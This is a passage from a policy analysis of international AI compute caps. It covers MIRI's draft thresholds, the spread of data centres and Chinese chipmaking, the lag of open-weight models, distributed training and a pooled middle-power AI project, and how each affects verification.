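MIRI's draft partly covers this. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it separately bans post-training above 10²³ operations, which would restrict large efforts to turn existing models into better reasoners. But it would not stop someone from letting a finished model work longer on each problem or running many copies at once. The copies do not need fast connections between them, so an owner could divide them among small clusters.

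How much this matters depends on how much computation a dangerous task takes. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* argues that running costs are usually too small to stop a malicious user, and cites research in which models developed software exploits for about $24 each. A critic replied that the cost does matter for tasks at the edge of what models can do.

As with training, concentration may help more with an agreement about the balance of power than with one to stop people from using AI to design weapons. Someone who wants a single weapon design needs one good answer, and might get it from a small cluster left running for weeks. A government that wants a lasting economic or military lead needs models to do a great deal of work, which still takes large data centres.

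AI research is a difficult case because it might need a lot of computation but no large training run. Barnett warns that a model able to automate this research could improve algorithms quickly just by running. In the formula, *g* would then grow with the compute available for running models, and the training threshold would have to fall faster to keep up. Other inputs, such as the need to test ideas, could limit this effect. If the best methods show their value only in large runs, a cap on training would slow automated researchers as well as human ones.

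An agreement that covered the computation used to run models would need to distinguish permitted from prohibited work inside data centres that serve ordinary customers. This would require continuing access to workloads, which is the kind of access the United States and China are least likely to grant each other.

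## The spread of chips, data centres and open models

Better algorithms reduce the compute that a dangerous project needs, and chips, data centres and trained models are reaching more countries. This spread could undermine the assumption that frontier compute is concentrated in a few core states and will stay there for as long as an agreement has to last.

The tradeoff between depth and breadth depends on how many more states would have to accept deep verification, which depends on the compute threshold. MIRI's draft sets a cap of 10²⁴ operations, which a thousand H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could reach in a month. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷, which would take about 320,000 H100s 90 days at the same speed.

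### New hosts

In May 2025 the Emirati company G42 and several American partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build it, OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, and the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, has said it wants 1.9 gigawatts of data centres by 2030. In October 2025 Google said it would spend about $15 billion over five years on a gigawatt-scale site in the Indian city of Visakhapatnam.

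At 10 megawatts for every ten thousand H100s, the three plans come to nearly 4 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Newer chips will provide more compute per megawatt, but they will do the same for new sites in the United States. Even if all three plans are built in full, they will probably reduce the American share of the world's compute only a little. They would change ownership even less, since American companies would operate the sites in Abu Dhabi and Visakhapatnam.

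The plans matter more when measured against a threshold. An agreement with a cap of 10²⁴ operations would have had to take all three countries into account even without the plans, because they very probably already have a few thousand H100s, enough to pass that cap within weeks. If the cap were 10²⁷, the plans would newly bring them within reach of it, since a full gigawatt of H100s could perform that many operations in 29 days. Malaysia is already within reach, because the Nusajaya campus in Johor could pass 10²⁷ in about two months if all of its 473 megawatts supplied chips as efficient as the H100.

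Europe's plans involve more public money. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) lists the Jupiter supercomputer in Germany, which has 24,000 AI processors, and a French machine due in 2026. The European Union also plans five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with at least 100,000 specialised chips. If those chips match the average Nvidia chip of 2026, equal to 3.9 H100s by Epoch's figures, each site could perform 10²⁷ operations in about 74 days. Up to five more countries could then host computations of that size.

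Some new hosts would have heavier duties than others. Inspectors at Visakhapatnam would mostly see Google's secrets, so India's position would resemble Indonesia's at Batam. A cluster belonging to the Saudi state or a European government is more likely to hold that government's own work, and the government may resist inspection as firmly as a core state would.

Some of this planned capacity may never be built. Federal Reserve staff charted planned clusters up to 2030 and included smaller projects that had no completion year. They left China out because so little is known about its plans, so the chart cannot show whether the gap between the two largest hosts will grow or shrink.

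### New makers

Nearly all the chips for these sites would come from the supply chain that the United States and its allies control. If they cut off a country, it would need another supplier, and China is the only one likely to emerge soon.

In September 2026 Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, brought forward the launch of its next flagship processor from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, and said its networking would soon link up to 100,000 chips in a cluster, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that customers have deployed more than 1,000 of its earlier "super-nodes", which each connect many chips into one system. Huawei also estimates that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, though it gave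 no sales figures, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. Nvidia cannot freely sell its best chips in China, so the comparison would mean little even if it were accurate.

Independent analysts consider Huawei a much smaller producer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, or 6% at the high end of the uncertainty range. The Council on Foreign Relations, in an article defending American export controls, assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips and still arrived at 4%, falling to 2% in 2027. Huawei can therefore sell everything it makes and still be a minor producer by world standards.

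China's main shortage in making AI chips is memory. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, conservatively estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of them for Huawei's Ascend processors, it could make tens of millions a year, but there would be enough high-bandwidth memory for only a few of them. According to Epoch AI, Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and will probably use up the last of them in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips that year will have Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, while half will use a slower kind of memory. If Huawei has to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

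Lithography limits how good each chip can be. China cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, and Epoch AI does not expect it to have its own until after 2030. SMIC prints fine features by exposing the silicon several times with older machines, which is slower and riskier. Huawei aims to stack layers of circuitry to match the transistor density of a far more advanced process by 2031. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend chip built this way in 2030, two years after Nvidia's equivalent. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* describes China's access to advanced processors, memory and packaging as severely constrained.

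The chips are also harder to use for training. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but the attempt failed and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer chips in Inner Mongolia, but to run its models rather than train them. That order is half the chips of that type that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

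An agreement has to include China anyway, so Chinese chipmaking does not by itself increase the number of states that need deep verification. That number would grow if China exported the chips. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says the company has no plans for large-scale exports while it cannot meet demand at home, though a few countries with urgent needs may get some. The Straits Times, citing Bloomberg, reports that Huawei is exploring Malaysia and Egypt as markets.

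Comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's understates what small exports could do. One per cent of Huawei's 2026 output is 8,800 H100-equivalents, enough to pass MIRI's cap in just over three days. On Epoch's optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. One per cent of the lower figure could perform 10²⁷ operations in eight months. Until about 2030, a shortage of Chinese chips will help limit what embargoed countries can get. After that, the embargo will depend much more on China's willingness to take part.

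### Finished models

A country can also obtain advanced AI by downloading an open-weight model. The developer publishes the model's parameters, and anyone with suitable chips can then run and modify it.

Epoch AI measured how far open models trailed closed ones between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher. Epoch thinks the real gap may be larger because open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions their developers cannot practise on, and because companies do not always release their best closed models.

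The lag is similar for hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI (2026), also put GLM-5.2 four months behind on hacking, but six months behind overall. The gap may have stopped shrinking, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* placed GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on hacking in October.

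A rule on training cannot control a model after its release, when copies may be on thousands of computers in countries outside the agreement. AISI notes that users can remove the safeguards and share copies, and that the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Denying a country chips also does little if it already has the few needed to run the model.

However, a training cap would stop the supply of new open models if China complied with it. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and that recent models from DeepSeek and Z.ai took more than 4 × 10²⁴. All exceed MIRI's cap. States outside the agreement would keep the existing models and could train them further. MIRI's draft bans such post-training above 10²³ operations, but a thousand H100s could perform that many in three days.

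Governments could also regulate the decision to release a model's weights. In August 2026 Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). By mid-October Epoch AI ranked it as the top open-weight model on hacking. Z.ai chose to delay the release. A binding rule on release would need the agreement of very few governments, because most developers of leading open models are in China or the United States. The rule would have to be in place before a dangerous release, and it would do nothing about stolen models.

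The compute an open model needs depends on how much work its user wants from it. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each *token*, a word or piece of a word. At two operations per parameter, a token takes 44 billion operations. If an H100 achieves a tenth of its rated speed on this work, it can process about 200 million tokens a day. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, could process about 3 billion a day. AISI allowed each attempt at its simulated attack 100 million tokens, so such a cluster could make about thirty attempts a day. AISI estimates that an attempt costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

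Running AI for a whole economy takes far more. City News Service reports that China's models process around 500 trillion tokens a day. At the same rate, that would take about 2.5 million H100s, though smaller models would reduce the number, as would the share of tokens that are read rather than generated, since reading takes less compute. Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than its raw computing power, so this barrier is falling too.

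Open models therefore don't increase the number of states that must join an agreement to cap training. But a rule on dangerous use would need nearly every state to join, because small clusters can run open models.

### Training across many sites

A developer might also avoid needing a large cluster by training one model in many places at once. Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centres, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. Both companies used large sites with very fast connections between them, so this kind of training does little to hide a project from inspectors.

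Training over ordinary internet connections would be more of a problem. In 2024 the American company Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion parameters, INTELLECT-1, on chips spread over three continents. Its size and the trillion tokens of training data imply about 6 × 10²² operations, a seventeenth of MIRI's cap and less than a thousandth of what the largest runs use today. The company reported that the chips spent 83% of their time computing, compared with 96% when all the sites were in the United States. Other groups have since begun larger runs.

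Training a model across several sites is difficult because each site has to keep its copy of the model consistent with the others, and larger models have more to exchange. Sites can save time by exchanging updates less often, but their copies then diverge and may learn less from the same computation. Abecassis and colleagues want to link data centres across borders, but even they expect concentrated compute to perform slightly better. Nobody has publicly shown that the losses from splitting up training would stay small for a frontier model.

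A low cap is vulnerable even if they do not. A hundred unmonitored clusters of 16 H100s, losing a fifth of their speed to communication, could together perform 10²⁴ operations in about 23 days. MIRI's draft would count them as a single cluster, but inspectors would first have to discover that they were linked. If the clusters were spread across twenty countries, no country would have a building that stood out. The agreement might then need inspection rights in all twenty, and concentration is supposed to make that breadth unnecessary.

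### What keeps compute concentrated

Several forces work against diffusion, and the strongest is that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If both trends continue, the largest run's share of new chips will double each year. Fewer developers will then be able to afford to train frontier models, even as more countries acquire chips. The doubling cannot continue indefinitely, because a single run would eventually need all the chips in the world.

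Cost has a similar effect. Abecassis and colleagues project that the hardware cost of a leading cluster will rise from $3 billion in 2025 to $20.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading training run from about $0.5 billion to $6.6 billion. They extend past growth rates and warn that the numbers are unreliable. Most of the other forecasts they cite are higher, including one by Anthropic's chief executive that a training run will cost $5–10 billion by 2026.

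Buyers with enough money may still be unable to get the components they need. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia will take 52% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2026, and reports that even Nvidia is reducing the memory in next year's flagship because of cost and shortages. Smaller buyers have less bargaining power. TSMC's advanced packaging also limits supply, and its largest customers are American.

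A gigawatt cluster needs about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, which rules out most countries as hosts. But developers who cannot get enough power at home look for it abroad, and cheap energy is one reason they have gone to the Gulf. A power shortage in the United States would therefore move some clusters to new host countries without making them smaller.

These forces keep the most advanced AI in a few hands, but they do not raise the price of a fixed capability. A cap on training could even weaken them. American developers buy so many chips partly because they expect to train ever larger models. If a treaty stopped that training, some of the memory and packaging they now use could go to other buyers, and older chips might become cheap. But the shortage would continue if developers used the chips to run existing models instead. The production limits in MIRI's draft could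 prevent a glut, but they would apply only to factories under the agreement's control.

### A pooled project among middle powers

In a memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues describe how mid-sized economies could build frontier models together. They call the potential members "bridge powers", meaning countries with substantial talent and computing power but too little of either to stay at the frontier alone. They propose a partnership like Airbus or CERN, the European physics laboratory, with a few main sites and shared rights to the results.

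The memo claims that existing, planned and achievable capacity is probably sufficient to produce frontier models within a few years, though keeping up afterwards would take much more investment. By its figures, the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025. Working together for 90 days, those chips could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training two leading models of that year, GPT-5 and Grok 4, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁶ operations respectively, though it labels these estimates speculative. On this rough comparison, the pooled chips were enough to train one frontier model, but only if they were used for nothing else during that time.

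Whether the five European gigafactories could match the largest training runs in late 2027 depends on how large those runs are now. With average Nvidia chips of 2026, the gigafactories would have about 2 million H100-equivalents and could perform 6 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. If the largest runs used 10²⁶ operations at the start of 2026 and grow fivefold a year, they will use 2.5 × 10²⁷ by late 2027, less than half of what the gigafactories could perform. If we start instead from the estimate for Grok 4, the same growth rate gives 2.8 × 10²⁸, almost five times what the gigafactories could perform.

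Both results assume that all five sites open on time and can train one model together. A single site could perform only 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations. Developers also need a lot of compute for experiments before a final training run. The memo counts more than €20 billion in EU commitments, which would buy about one leading cluster at the price projected for 2028. The claim that capacity suffices is therefore plausible if the aim is to produce one competitive model, but weak if the aim is to stay at the frontier.

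The memo's estimate of the talent available to other countries is also optimistic. It says 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes researchers who left for California decades ago, and many of them may not want to move back.

American consent would matter more than money or talent. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in a note that their plan assumes continued access to advanced hardware, much of which American companies sell. The United States could refuse to supply the chips, or supply them only if the partners accepted inspectors. This supports the concentration argument, because a core state would have control over its most capable potential rivals until the chips arrived.

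Under a limit of 10²⁷ operations, the gigafactories would turn these countries from minor participants into essential ones. The clusters they had in October 2025 would together have needed a year to reach the limit, while the five new sites together could reach it in 15 days. A joint project might simplify inspection, because one agreement with the partnership could cover every site. But the memo presents the project partly as a way to stop the United States and China from setting the rules alone, so the project's members would expect to help write any rule that bound them.

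The table sets these developments side by side, counting as added only the states that would newly need deep verification.

| Channel | Speed | States added | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| New host states | Large sites due between 2026 and 2030 | At 10²⁷ operations, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India, plus up to five in Europe; at 10²⁴, few, because most already have enough chips | Lengthens the list of core states, though suppliers can still demand inspection before delivery |
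| Chinese chipmaking | Under 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026; main limits may ease around 2030 | None unless China exports; then potentially every large customer | Makes an embargo depend on China |
| Open-weight models | About four to seven months behind closed ones | None for a training cap; nearly all for a rule on use | Leaves a training cap intact but defeats most rules on use |
| Training across many sites | Public runs over the internet still far below the frontier | None yet at 10²⁷; possibly dozens at 10²⁴ | Would extend inspection to small sites in many countries |
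| Pooled middle-power project | From about 2027, if the European sites open on time | Mostly the same European hosts | Adds a capable bloc that wants a say in the rules, but one that still needs American chips |
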